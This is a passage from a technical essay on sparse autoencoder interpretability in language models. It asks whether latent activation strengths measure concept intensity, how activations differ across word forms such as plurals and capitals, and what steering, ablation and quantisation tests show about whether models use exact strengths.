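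*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, a 2026 follow-up, trained SAEs on this toy model to see what happens to the order of the two inputs. In one SAE, the strength of a single latent correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Scaling the graded latent made the model swap the two tokens in 49.8% of all outputs and in 77.8% of those where the latent was active. Scaling has no effect on an inactive latent because its value is zero, so these figures imply that the latent was active in about 64% of cases.

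The swaps are better evidence than the correlation. As with the Arabic latent, a correlation across all inputs could come partly from whether the latent is on or off. Scaling a latent that is already on changes only its value, and this reversed the order in most cases. Binary coders like those of Quirke and colleagues would lose this information. But the figures describe one latent in one SAE, so they show that such latents can exist but don't establish that they are common.

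Even toy transformers can represent relations without using magnitude. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer model that learned to look up facts perfectly. Its first layer writes an approximate sum of the entity and relation vectors as an address, and stores the answer separately. The second layer finds the answer by matching the address.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes a broader alternative: models have a second code for how features interact. "Surprise" would have one effect alongside "birthday" and another alongside "diagnosis", so a latent's strength would tell us little unless we knew which other latents were active. He trained a second network to predict an SAE's reconstruction error in OpenLLaMA-3B from the SAE's latents, which reduced the error by 23%. This is weak evidence for a separate code, because 95.5% of the improvement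 came from the linear part of the network, and a larger SAE might also have captured some of that improvement.

### Which of these contradict the hypothesis

Bhalla and colleagues treat curved manifolds as outside the linear representation hypothesis because they read the hypothesis as giving each concept a single ray. The 2022 formula supports that reading. But under Olah's two criteria, addition and scaling, a multidimensional feature is still linear if every point on it has its own ray, along which only the intensity changes. A probe for "Tuesday" still finds a direction, but that direction has no special status among the infinitely many on the circle.

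The weekday circle seems to meet this condition, since Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle when Engels and colleagues varied the radius. They tested only one layer of one model and measured the radius from the average vector instead of from zero, which the criteria permit because a bias can shift the zero point. The counting curve probably meets the condition too, because its points differ mainly in direction. The best evidence for multidimensional features therefore comes from large language models and is consistent with Olah's version.

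If the days of the week are arranged in a circle, the activation of a single latent does not measure intensity alone. If a vector of length 1 points at Wednesday, adding 1 along the direction of a Tuesday latent turns it halfway towards Tuesday and increases its length to about 1.8. This changes both the day and the intensity. Changing the intensity without changing the day requires scaling all the latents in the group together. The feature as a whole can therefore meet the condition that scaling changes only intensity, even if no single latent does.

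The onion code breaks the condition. If the features are tokens, multiplying a token's vector by ten changes the token's position, not its intensity. If the features are tokens in particular positions, then "b in first place" and "b in second place" share a direction and differ only in length. Shifting the zero point can't fix this, because a ray with three or more positions would still have several meanings on the same side of zero. Giving every sequence its own direction would take about 20 trillion directions for sequences of nine tokens. Addition still holds, since the state is a sum of token vectors. The code is a counterexample to the claim that networks represent everything linearly, but it comes from small recurrent networks, and the larger ones in the same study didn't need it.

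The toy transformer is a harder case. With tokens as features, it also breaks the condition, because raising the weight of "b" from 0.3 to 0.9 moves it from second place to first. But the same vector has another description:

$$\alpha a + \beta b = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}(a+b) + \frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}(a-b)$$

In this description, every positive multiple of $a-b$ means "a before b", and every positive multiple of $b-a$ means the reverse, so scaling never changes the order. But each pair of tokens needs a separate direction. 30 tokens form 435 pairs, and the directions overlap heavily. If the token vectors are at right angles and equally long, $a-b$ and $a-c$ have a cosine of 0.5. Whether the model violates the hypothesis depends on which description matches what its later layers compute. The SAE latent does violate it, because scaling that latent alone reverses the order.

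The condition is also vague. If a model stored the length of a line along a single ray, 80 characters could count as a higher intensity of the same feature as 40 or as a different meaning, and Olah's criteria don't settle which. I think the useful question is whether later layers treat the longer vector as a stronger version of the same thing, which we can only learn by intervening on the model.

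*Order by Scale* leaves the search for relative magnitudes in large language models to future work. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters have an "ordinal vector" that selects a fact by its place in the order of mention. This vector achieved 68% to 87% of the maximum possible effect in the Qwen2.5 models and 46% in Qwen3-8B. That fits a code based on direction better than one based on length, although the vectors for different places could differ in both direction and length.

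## Comparing activation across forms of the same word

If a latent activates with different strengths on " dog", " dogs" and " Dog", the pattern of differences can help distinguish the competing explanations. The comparison needs a latent for the word's meaning, such as "dog" or "animal", because every explanation predicts that a latent for plural nouns will activate differently on " dog" and " dogs".

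### What each view predicts

The table gives the predicted strength on the second form relative to the first:

| Change of form | Degree or evidence | Token identity and frequency | Autoencoder | More than one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural: " dog", " dogs" | Equal | Higher on the more common form | Gap changes from one SAE to another | One latent falls as a related one rises |
| Tense: " walk", " walked" | Equal | Higher on the more common form | Gap changes from one SAE to another | Strength peaks at one time and falls on either side |
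| Capitals: " dog", " Dog" | Equal degree, slightly weaker evidence | Lower on " Dog", but higher on " London" than on " london" | Zero if the latent has split by case | One latent falls as a related one rises |
| Misspelling: " dog", " dgo" | Equal degree if the model recognises the word, weaker evidence | Much lower | Low, because the SAE rarely saw the vector | No clear prediction |
| Rare synonym: " car", " automobile" | Equal | Lower | Zero if the rare word has a latent that absorbs the general one | Lower, as for a neighbouring point on a curve |
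| Translation: " dog", " perro" | Equal if the model knows the language | Unrelated | Depends on the languages in the SAE's training text | No clear prediction |

Capitalisation is the most useful of these comparisons, because names such as " London" are most common in their capitalised form, which helps separate the effect of capitalisation from that of frequency. Nearly every view predicts a lower strength on a misspelling, so finding one would do little to distinguish between them. In translation, a high strength on " perro" would count against the token view, but a low one might just mean that the model is weaker in Spanish.

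### Latents for number and tense

Models seem to represent number and tense partly separately from the words that carry them, which fits the idea that " dogs" is represented as "dog" plus a plural direction. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and of Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each grammatical concept in each language, they trained a linear probe to recognise the concept in a sentence, then estimated which 32 latents had the largest effect on the probe. The overlap between languages, measured as shared latents divided by all latents listed, reached 50% for some concepts.

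One of the shared latents fires on plural nouns, including the English "students", the German "Frauen" and the Indonesian "lelaki-lelaki", which forms the plural by repeating the word for "man". These nouns have no token or ending in common, so token identity can't explain why one latent responds to all of them. Another shared latent fires on past-tense verbs in several languages.

Brinkmann and colleagues then set to zero every latent on the lists of at least two languages. The average performance of the Llama 3 probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these latents lowered it to 67%, so a small number of latents accounts for most of the drop. The researchers also changed the grammar of the models' translations by forcing such latents to new values, which is better evidence that the models use them than the probe results are. They don't report whether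 the plural latent activates as strongly on "Frauen" as on "students".

Solinsky and Pakhomov looked at strengths more closely in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and searched for latents whose strengths on singular and plural nouns don't overlap. Their measure was Cliff's delta,

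$$\delta = P(s_{\text{plural}} > s_{\text{singular}}) - P(s_{\text{singular}} > s_{\text{plural}})$$

where the two strengths come from a random plural noun and a random singular one. Delta is 1 if every plural has a higher strength than every singular. It depends only on the order, so a latent with strengths of 2.0 and 2.1 on two singulars and 2.2 and 2.3 on two plurals gets the same score as one that jumps from 0 to 5.

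To test what these latents do, Solinsky and Pakhomov copied a plural latent's strength from a sentence like "The dogs that the woman sees" to the same position in "The dog that the woman sees", and vice versa. They measured the effect on the model's predictions of singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. Lowering the latent on a plural noun shifted predictions toward singular verbs more easily than raising it on a singular noun shifted them toward plural verbs. Latents for singular nouns also had less effect than latents for plural nouns. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats an unmarked noun as singular. They got similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

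If the vector for " dogs" has a component that the vector for " dog" lacks, that component alone could make a "dog" latent activate less strongly in an SAE that rescales vectors to length one. It could also push a weak "dog" latent out of the top $k$ in a TopK SAE.

Even the plural latents depend on more than number. One in the model's embedding table seemed to respond specifically to plurals that refer to people, such as "children", and another to plurals for living things. If a "plural" latent activates more strongly on one of " children" and " tables" than on the other, the difference could therefore reflect the kind of thing each noun refers to.

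Another latent shows why researchers need to measure activation in unmodified sentences as well as intervene. When Solinsky and Pakhomov increased this latent's activation at the end of sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. But in unmodified sentences, its activation varied with whether the nearer noun, "woman" in this example, was singular or plural, so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with "dogs".

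Searching for grammatical latents by label would be even less reliable. Neuronpedia labels one latent in Llama 3.1 8B as representing suffixes that form plurals or the present tense. But the tokens it promotes most include "upid", "ewart", "udios" and "ream", which complete "stupid", "Stewart", "studios" and "stream", so it looks more like a latent for words split after "st".

### Capital letters

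Some latents seem to activate regardless of capitalisation. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) lists the latents that are active on the word "Bayesian" and the words that activate each of them most. For one latent, those words are "bay", "Bay" and "BAY". Bayesian statistics has nothing to do with bays, so this latent appears to respond to the letters. Similar activation strengths across capitalised and lower-case forms are therefore not enough to show that a latent measures a concept.

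A miss on a capitalised form is also hard to interpret. Quirke and colleagues point out that their binary "search" latent misses a capitalised "Search" in a list of book titles. Capitalisation probably isn't the whole explanation, because the list contains the capitalised word twice, in "Search for Meaning" and "God in Search of Man". The list is one of the latent's activating examples, so the latent probably fired on the other instance. Because the latent can only be 0 or 1, its output doesn't show whether the missed instance was just below the cutoff or far from it.

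### Symbols and words

A three-part LessWrong series, *A Black Box Made Less Opaque*, changes the form more drastically, from expressions like "2 + 2" to "two plus two". The first part, *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, looked for latents in GPT-2 Small selective for one of seven kinds of text. The latent for mathematics fired mainly on operators such as +, = and ^, including in Python code. The latent for Python fired on syntax such as a closing bracket followed by a colon. The evidence is thin because the test used only 70 texts. LessWrong also automatically rejected the post under its rule against writing that relies heavily on language models.

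The later parts used 241 sets of matched texts, one of which is "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The second part found that the most selective latents in GPT-2 mostly responded to the form of the text, and the third, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, repeated the test with Gemma 2 9B. The low overlaps between forms, 0.15 and 0.18, come from comparing lists of five latents. Two such lists have an overlap of 1/9 (0.11) if they share one latent and 2/8 (0.25) if they share two. On average, two forms of a topic therefore shared between one and two of their five most selective latents, though about a third of the pairs shared none.

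The full set of latents gave a different result. The post compared whole lists of latent strengths by their cosine, which counts large strengths more than small ones:

| Model | Same topic, different form | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.70 |

In both models, texts on the same topic had more similar activations than texts on different topics, even when their form differed. The gap was smaller in Gemma, where far more latents are active on any text. Much of what the models represent about "8-3" seems to carry over to "eight minus three", but the best single latent for one form might not be active on the other.

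This is a problem for anyone who treats a single latent as the measure of a concept. The comparison doesn't show why the latent disappears, because going from symbols to words changes every token, how common each token is and how many there are. The selective latents might track particular tokens, or the SAE might have split a broader concept by form. The post also counts a latent as active only at a strength of 5 or more, which its author calls a somewhat arbitrary threshold. A latent at 5.1 on one form and 4.9 on another would count as active only on the first.

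### Latents that miss similar text

Most latents fire reliably on text that resembles their examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this without using labels, on an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with good automatic explanations, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of these fired on at most a fifth.

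Bad imitation doesn't fully explain the misses. In a blind comparison, human judges found 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. But the test probably underestimates how often latents miss, since it excluded rare latents and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. In SAEs of this size, 79% of latents didn't qualify.

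The test can also miss differences between forms of the same word. The language model writes new passages by imitating the examples, so if every example has " dog" in lower case, the new passages probably will too. A latent could then get a perfect score even if it never fires on " Dog". Tian and colleagues also counted only whether a latent fired, and they suggest that future work account for how strongly it fires.

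*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. The study used TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and grouped latents by how often they fire. In the widest SAE, with 128 active latents per input, common latents stayed active 96% of the time, compared with 59% for the rare group, which fire on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs.

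The cutoff seems to explain many of these losses. Latents whose scores were closest to it on the original text disappeared on the paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. If a "dog" latent only just passes the cutoff on " Dog", a trivial change elsewhere in the sentence could switch it off. Recording only the final strengths would then show a drop to zero, even though the pre-activation had barely changed.

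The two studies disagree about which SAEs have the most misses. Tian and colleagues found more misses in wider SAEs and fewer when more latents were active. Huang and colleagues found that width made little difference to the rare group, but that raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the group's average sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.50. The studies used different models, texts and frequency ranges, any of which could explain the disagreement. Neither result necessarily applies to a latent for a single word, which would usually fire too seldom to be in Huang and colleagues' rare group.

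Context can change how strongly a latent activates even when the token stays the same. For 1,000 prompts, Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured latents at the same place in the text while changing what surrounded it. In all 27 SAEs they tested, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper changed the latents' activations more than small edits to punctuation or wording did. They selected latents with large, consistent changes, so the result doesn't show how much a typical latent's activation changes. Still, someone comparing " dog" in one sentence with " Dog" in another could easily mistake an effect of context for an effect of capitalization.

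### The missing study

No published study appears to have measured how strongly latents fire on different forms of the same word while holding frequency fixed. Solinsky and Pakhomov come closest. They compiled 1,700 singular-plural pairs of English nouns in which both forms are single lower-case tokens, so token count can't explain a difference between them. But they used such nouns to find latents for grammatical number, not to test whether a latent for the noun's meaning fires equally strongly on both forms, and they don't appear to have matched the forms by frequency.

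Frequency matters even for regular forms, which a model could in principle build by rule. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, studied how the language model GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". They gave it 200 invented adjectives absent from its training text. GPT-J preferred "-ness" for "pepulative", although known adjectives ending in "-lative" more often take "-ity". An exception is "manipulative", since "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" 26 times. Where usage varies, a model that draws analogies with stored words, weighted by frequency, predicted GPT-J's choices better than a rule-based model.

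For words whose nouns follow a regular pattern, GPT-J's behaviour also depended on how frequent each word was. Hofmann and colleagues studied the model's output, not its activations, but their result suggests that a language model might store " dogs" partly as its own item instead of always building it from "dog" and a plural. If so, a difference in activation between two forms could come from frequency even with a perfect SAE.

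### A design that would separate the views

A controlled study could start with categories that have many members, such as animals and cities. Researchers would use half of the words to select latents and train probes, and the other half for measurement. Choosing latents this way avoids relying on labels. The test words should include names such as " London" and nouns that are more common in the plural. GPT-J would be convenient because its training text is public, so researchers can count how often each form occurs.

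Using only single-token forms would exclude many words. In the Pythia vocabulary, for example, " say" is one token, but the all-capitals form splits into "SA" and "Y". A comparison that includes multi-token forms has to treat token count as another variable.

Delisle and Tan's test of subject-verb agreement is a good model for the sentences. They combined ten sentence templates with 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, each in the singular and plural, which gives 10 × 80 × 40 = 32,000 prompts. They kept examples of equal token length with corresponding words at the same positions, and used separate templates and words for selecting latents and for testing them. A study of word forms would put each form in every sentence. Some sentences should make the coming word hard to predict, and others should make it almost certain.

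Researchers should encode each token separately and record the latent's pre-activation, the SAE's cutoff and the final strength. The first LessWrong post found almost no selective latents until its author corrected two mistakes, one of which was averaging the activation vectors before encoding them. If a latent's pre-activations on two tokens are 2 and −2, encoding first gives strengths of 2 and 0, which average to 1, whereas averaging first gives a pre-activation of 0, so the latent appears not to respond to either token.

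The study would then repeat the measurements with several kinds of SAE and several random seeds for each. It would also need a linear probe on the raw activation vectors, to check what the model itself represents. The probe has to learn "animal" from other words and be tested on "dog". If its training data labeled both " dog" and " Dog" as "animal", training could make the probe's outputs for the two more similar, and equal outputs would then be little evidence about the model.

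A regression can separate the effects. For each form of each word in each context,

$$s = \alpha_{\text{word}} + \kappa_{\text{context}} + \beta\, C + \gamma \log_{10} n + \tau\, T + \varepsilon$$

where $s$ is the strength, $C$ is 1 for a capitalised form and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the form's frequency, $T$ is its number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The constants $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ allow for differences between words and between contexts. A second term like $\beta C$ would cover plurals.

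Here is an example with invented numbers. An animal latent reads the two forms of "dog" and a city latent reads the two forms of "London". Strengths from different latents have no common unit, so each latent's strengths are scaled to average 1 over its two forms:

| Token | Occurrences per million tokens | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| " dog" | 100 | 1.20 |
| " Dog" | 10 | 0.80 |
| " london" | 0.5 | 0.75 |
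| " London" | 50 | 1.25 |

All four forms are single tokens and appear in the same contexts, so only capitalization and frequency differ within each pair. From " dog" to " Dog", frequency falls by a factor of ten and strength falls by 0.4, so $\beta - \gamma = -0.4$. From " london" to " London", frequency rises by a factor of 100 and strength rises by 0.5, so $\beta + 2\gamma = 0.5$. Solving these equations gives $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\beta = -0.1$. Frequency therefore accounts for three quarters of the gap between " dog" and " Dog", and someone who compared only those two forms would wrongly attribute the whole one-third drop in the latent's strength to the capital.

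The same gaps could have different causes, which the other measurements help to distinguish. Each cell in the next table gives the change from the lower-case to the capitalised form, first for "dog" and then for "London". "Related latents combined" is the length of the vector that all the concept's latents together contribute to the reconstruction.

| First SAE | Second SAE | Probe | First SAE, strong context | Related latents combined | View favoured |
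|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Degree |
| −0.4, 0.5 | −0.4, 0.5 | −0.4, 0.5 | 0, 0 | −0.4, 0.5 | Evidence |
| −0.4, 0.5 | −0.4, 0.5 | −0.4, 0.5 | −0.4, 0.5 | −0.4, 0.5 | Token frequency |
| −0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, −0.1 | 0, 0 | −0.4, 0.5 | 0, 0 | Autoencoder |
| −0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, −0.1 | −0.2, 0.2 | −0.4, 0.5 | 0, 0 | More than one direction |

The evidence and frequency rows differ only in the strong context. Once the sentence has made a dog almost certain, the gap should close if " Dog" activates more weakly because it is poorer evidence of a dog, but remain if the token itself is responsible. In the autoencoder row, the gap changes with the SAE and the probe doesn't detect it. In the last row, the probe detects a gap because the forms point in different directions, but their combined length is the same.

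Two forms aren't enough to establish the last pattern, since for any two vectors, some direction gives both the same reading. A test needs at least three forms, such as " dog", " Dog" and " DOG". The table omits another possible result, in which the probe is flat but every SAE shows the same frequency-related gap. That would suggest that the gap comes from the mix of tokens in the SAEs' training text, and retraining them on balanced samples could confirm this.

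Real data would probably combine several of these patterns. Two words are just enough to solve for $\beta$ and $\gamma$, with no data left to estimate the error, so a real study would need hundreds of words. Adding thousands of sentences about the same dog wouldn't make up for having too few words, because a form's frequency is the same in every sentence.

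## Whether the model uses the exact strength

A latent's strength could match a concept perfectly and still make no difference to the model's output. If later layers only detect whether the "dogs" direction is present, a strength of 2.6 on " dogs" and 1.6 on " dog" will lead to the same predictions. To find out whether the exact strength matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the predictions change.

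They do this by adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation vector. To move latent $i$ from strength $f_i$ to $f_i'$, they replace $x$ with

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$$

In separate tests, researchers remove the latent by setting $f_i'$ to zero, scale it by multiplying $f_i$ by some factor, or round every strength to the nearest of a few fixed levels.

The table applies these tests to two imaginary models. In one, the output is proportional to the latent's strength. In the other, the output is 1 if the strength is above 1, and 0 otherwise.

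| Change | Strength | Effect on a proportional output | Effect on an on/off output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on " dogs" | 2.6 → 0 | −2.6 | −1 |
| Remove on " dog" | 1.6 → 0 | −1.6 | −1 |
| Double on " dog" | 1.6 → 3.2 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Halve on " dog" | 1.6 → 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fixed level on " dogs" | 2.6 → 2.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed level on " dog" | 1.6 → 2.1 | +0.5 | 0 |

Removing the latent changes the output of both models, so it shows that a model uses the latent but not that it uses the exact strength. Halving the strength can also change both outputs if it falls below the cutoff. Setting the strength to a fixed level is the clearest of the three tests, because the latent stays on for both tokens and only the difference in strength between them disappears.

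### Removing a latent

Gao and colleagues removed latents to measure whether each one affects only a few next-token scores, a property they call ablation sparsity. Cho and colleagues used the same method to test single-token latents.

Strength is a poor guide to how much removal matters. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, draw attention to a footnote by Templeton and colleagues, who found that the effect of removing a latent correlated much better with its attribution than with its strength. Attribution is a cheap estimate of the removal effect. If $g$ is the gradient of the output, meaning how fast the output changes as the activation vector moves in each direction, then removing the latent changes the output by roughly

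$$-f_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

A latent with strength 4 and a slope $g \cdot d_i$ of 0.1 contributes 0.4, while one with strength 1 and a slope of 1 contributes 1. So a weaker latent can matter more than a stronger one, but the same latent could still matter more on tokens where it is stronger.

### From strength to probability

Near the end of the model, a latent's direct effect on a token's score is linear in its strength, so its effect on the token's odds is exponential, as in the earlier " leash" example. If a latent adds 1 per unit of strength to the score of token A and nothing to any other score, a strength of $f$ multiplies the odds of A by $e^f$:

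| Strength | Factor on the odds of A | Probability of A, if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Raising a latent's strength from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by the same factor as raising it from 4 to 5, but the first step adds less than 2 percentage points to the probability and the second adds 24. If a latent triples the odds at one strength, it multiplies them by 243 ($3^5$) at five times that strength.

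Weak activations are hard to interpret, perhaps in part because their direct effect on the output is so small that training did little to remove the misplaced ones.

In the last layer, then, the exact strength of such a latent affects the model's output, not just whether the latent is on. If each unit of strength adds 1 to the score of " bark", a difference of 1 in strength between " dogs" and " dog" changes the odds of " bark" by a factor of 2.7. This happens even if the difference comes from token frequency rather than anything to do with dogs. A difference in an earlier layer passes through more attention and feedforward blocks, which can amplify or cancel it.

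### Activation plateaus

Some evidence suggests that later layers cancel small changes. In an early report on work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stefan ran ten-token texts through GPT-2 Small and rotated the last token's activation vector near the start of the model. He turned it towards a random direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how much the output probabilities changed.

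The output barely changed until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees. He calls this flat region an activation plateau. When he started from an artificial vector with realistic statistics instead of one the model had produced, the output began to change immediately. This comparison matters because KL divergence, the measure he used, is always nearly flat for very small changes.

His explanation is error correction. Features stored in superposition interfere with each other, so the model may have learned to suppress small amounts of interference. A random change adds a small amount to each of thousands of inactive features, too little for any of them to count as present.

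If so, we can infer little from the plateau about the gap between 2.6 and 1.6. Turning a vector by 40 degrees moves its tip by about 68% of its length, but GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 dimensions. If that change were spread evenly over all of them, it would be about 2.5% of the vector's length along each one. This is only a rough figure, because the real changes weren't spread evenly. A difference in one latent's strength is concentrated in a single direction, so it could easily exceed the change the model corrects along that direction.

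The explanation is also about inactive features that start to activate, and Stefan notes that it ignores changes to features that are already active. A model could suppress activations below a threshold and still make full use of the strengths above it, much as a JumpReLU SAE does.

He also found that the plateau was shorter when he moved the vector towards another real activation vector, which presumably changes fewer features by larger amounts. He became less confident in this result because later work suggested that differences between his baselines might explain much of it. The report didn't test SAE directions, and he says even the plateaus may have a trivial explanation.

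### Two levels for every node

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, argue that a full explanation of a latent must show that it is active exactly when a concept is present and also either account for how strongly it activates or show that the strength doesn't matter.

To test this, they trained small transformers on Python code, with most weights fixed at zero so each unit connects to only a few others. For each of 20 tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task, and froze the rest at their average values. These units, which they call nodes, are parts of the model itself, such as neurons and attention channels, so the results don't depend on an SAE.

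They then replaced every node's value with one of two levels. A node with levels $\ell$ and $r$ outputs

$$\psi(x) = \begin{cases} \ell & \text{if } x < (\ell + r)/2 \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, with levels of 0 and 2.1, the cutoff is 1.05, so strengths of 1.6 and 2.6 both become 2.1. The researchers started each node at the levels that did the least damage and introduced the cutoff gradually during training. If the task loss stays low at the end, the circuit doesn't need the exact values.

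Models could still do many of the tasks when activations were limited to two levels. The results were very noisy, but models with more parameters generally tolerated this limit better when the number of nonzero weights stayed the same. Allowing more nonzero weights also helped, but it made the circuits larger, so the models with the smallest circuits weren't the ones in which activation strength mattered least.

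Every task was a choice between two completions, which may favour on/off values. Choosing between " warm", " hot" and " scalding" might require more levels.

Some nodes couldn't be reduced to two levels but were still understandable. One had three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Others, mostly in attention, grew steadily in value through the text so that the model would attend more to recent tokens. The model uses the exact strength of these nodes, but they measure a count or a position rather than the degree of some concept.

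### A strength that the model misreads

The node for lists is the clearest known case of a model relying on activation strength. The model must close a list with either one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a single channel, whose strength represents the depth of nesting. A second head applies a threshold to that strength, and the model writes two brackets only if the strength exceeds it.

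An average depends on the length of the text, so the same depth can give different strengths. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15:

| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Strength | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full model, which fails on long nested lists as the channel's strength falls. They also produced the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Ordinary dense models of similar ability were also prone to failing on the long lists.

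The exact strength therefore controls the model's answer, but it measures brackets per token, which matches nesting depth only when texts are about equally long. Labeling the channel "nesting depth" would misdescribe its value on a long list, even though the model uses it as a measure of depth. The signal also stays graded only until the second head, which makes it nearly binary.

The same paper describes a stricter test, taken from a method called causal scrubbing. If two values of a node mean the same thing, swapping them shouldn't affect the model's performance. The circuits passed for some tasks but not consistently. Researchers could apply this test to word forms by giving a "dogs" latent its " Dog" strength on " dog", leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and checking whether the predictions change. The test would suit word forms well because both strengths occur naturally and the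 latent stays on throughout.

### How many levels are enough

If two levels are too few for some latents, a few dozen might be enough. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activation vectors to someone who has the decoder. For each active latent, the message has to contain which latent it is and how strong it is. With $L_0$ active latents out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each strength, the length of the message is at most about

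$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

In one estimate, describing the activations of a public GPT-2 SAE takes 1,405 bits per token, with 65 of its 25,000 latents active and an assumed 7 bits for each latent's strength. About 950 of those bits identify the active latents, and the other 455, about a third of the total, give their strengths.

The 7 bits are an assumption. To find the precision an SAE needs, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose rounding the strengths more and more coarsely until the error exceeds a chosen tolerance. When they tried this on SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, rounding to about 5 bits per strength, or 32 levels, increased the squared error by about 0.0001, compared with a target error of 0.015.

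Thirty-two levels would preserve most differences between word forms. If they are spaced 0.25 apart from 0.25 to 8, strengths of 2.6 and 1.6 round to 2.5 and 1.5. With only four levels, at 2, 4, 6 and 8, both round to 2.

The digit experiment measured only reconstruction, so it doesn't show how precise the strengths must be for a language model to predict well. The procedure also works with a tolerance on the model's prediction loss, which would be more relevant. The binary coders of Quirke and colleagues, which have one level above zero, did raise the prediction loss. Some number of levels between one and 32 may be enough for a language model to predict as well as it does with exact values, and that number may differ a lot between latents. A fair test would also compare the rounding with random errors of the same size, because any error in the vector can raise the loss.

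### Scaling a latent

The most familiar causal test is steering, in which researchers scale a latent up or down while the model generates text and check whether the text changes as they would expect from the latent's label. Ronge and colleagues repeated some of Anthropic's steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers.

Their best example was a latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated more strongly the more relevant the text was to coffee, across four groups of sentences ranging from physics to cappuccinos. When they steered with this latent at a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. At −2, it no longer mentioned coffee when the prompt asked for a breakfast product from Brazil.

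Steering with other latents had less orderly effects. Without steering, the model gave baseball as its favourite sport. A tennis latent changed the answer to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis only at 2. A latent for coffee and health produced coffee at 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8, and by 8 the grammar was starting to break down. A latent labeled as being about pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and the answer was still a robin at 10.

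These detours may come from the sampling rather than from an erratic response to strength. Ronge and colleagues generated text by random sampling with a fixed seed. If steering raises the probability of "tennis" from 5% to 15%, the probabilities of other sports change too, and the same random number can select "soccer" instead of "baseball". Measuring the probability of "tennis" at each coefficient would show whether it rises smoothly.

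The effect of steering depended on the layer as well as the coefficient. Steering tended to produce chaotic text when applied in early layers and to have little effect in late ones, and it worked best in middle layers. Some latents needed coefficients of 10 or more. The researchers present these as examples and didn't estimate how common each pattern is.

Context also affects what a latent's strength means. One latent, labeled as referring to wine and coffee, fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on "coffee" alone. Another, labeled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". When steered with this latent at a coefficient of −20, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The steering effect was consistent and fitted the latent's activations, but the label was wrong.

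Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, studied the link between labels and steering more systematically, using 90 SAEs for three language models. They scored each SAE on how well explanations predicted when its latents fired, and on how well steering added the intended concept while keeping the text fluent and on task. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30. Without ties, this means the SAE with better explanations was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When they selected the latents that steered best, the correlation fell to about zero.

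A good label is therefore weak evidence that scaling a latent will have the expected effect. The explanation score treats latents as on or off, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with strength. Wang and colleagues chose the best steering factor for each concept, so their scores don't show this either.

### Strengths outside the natural range

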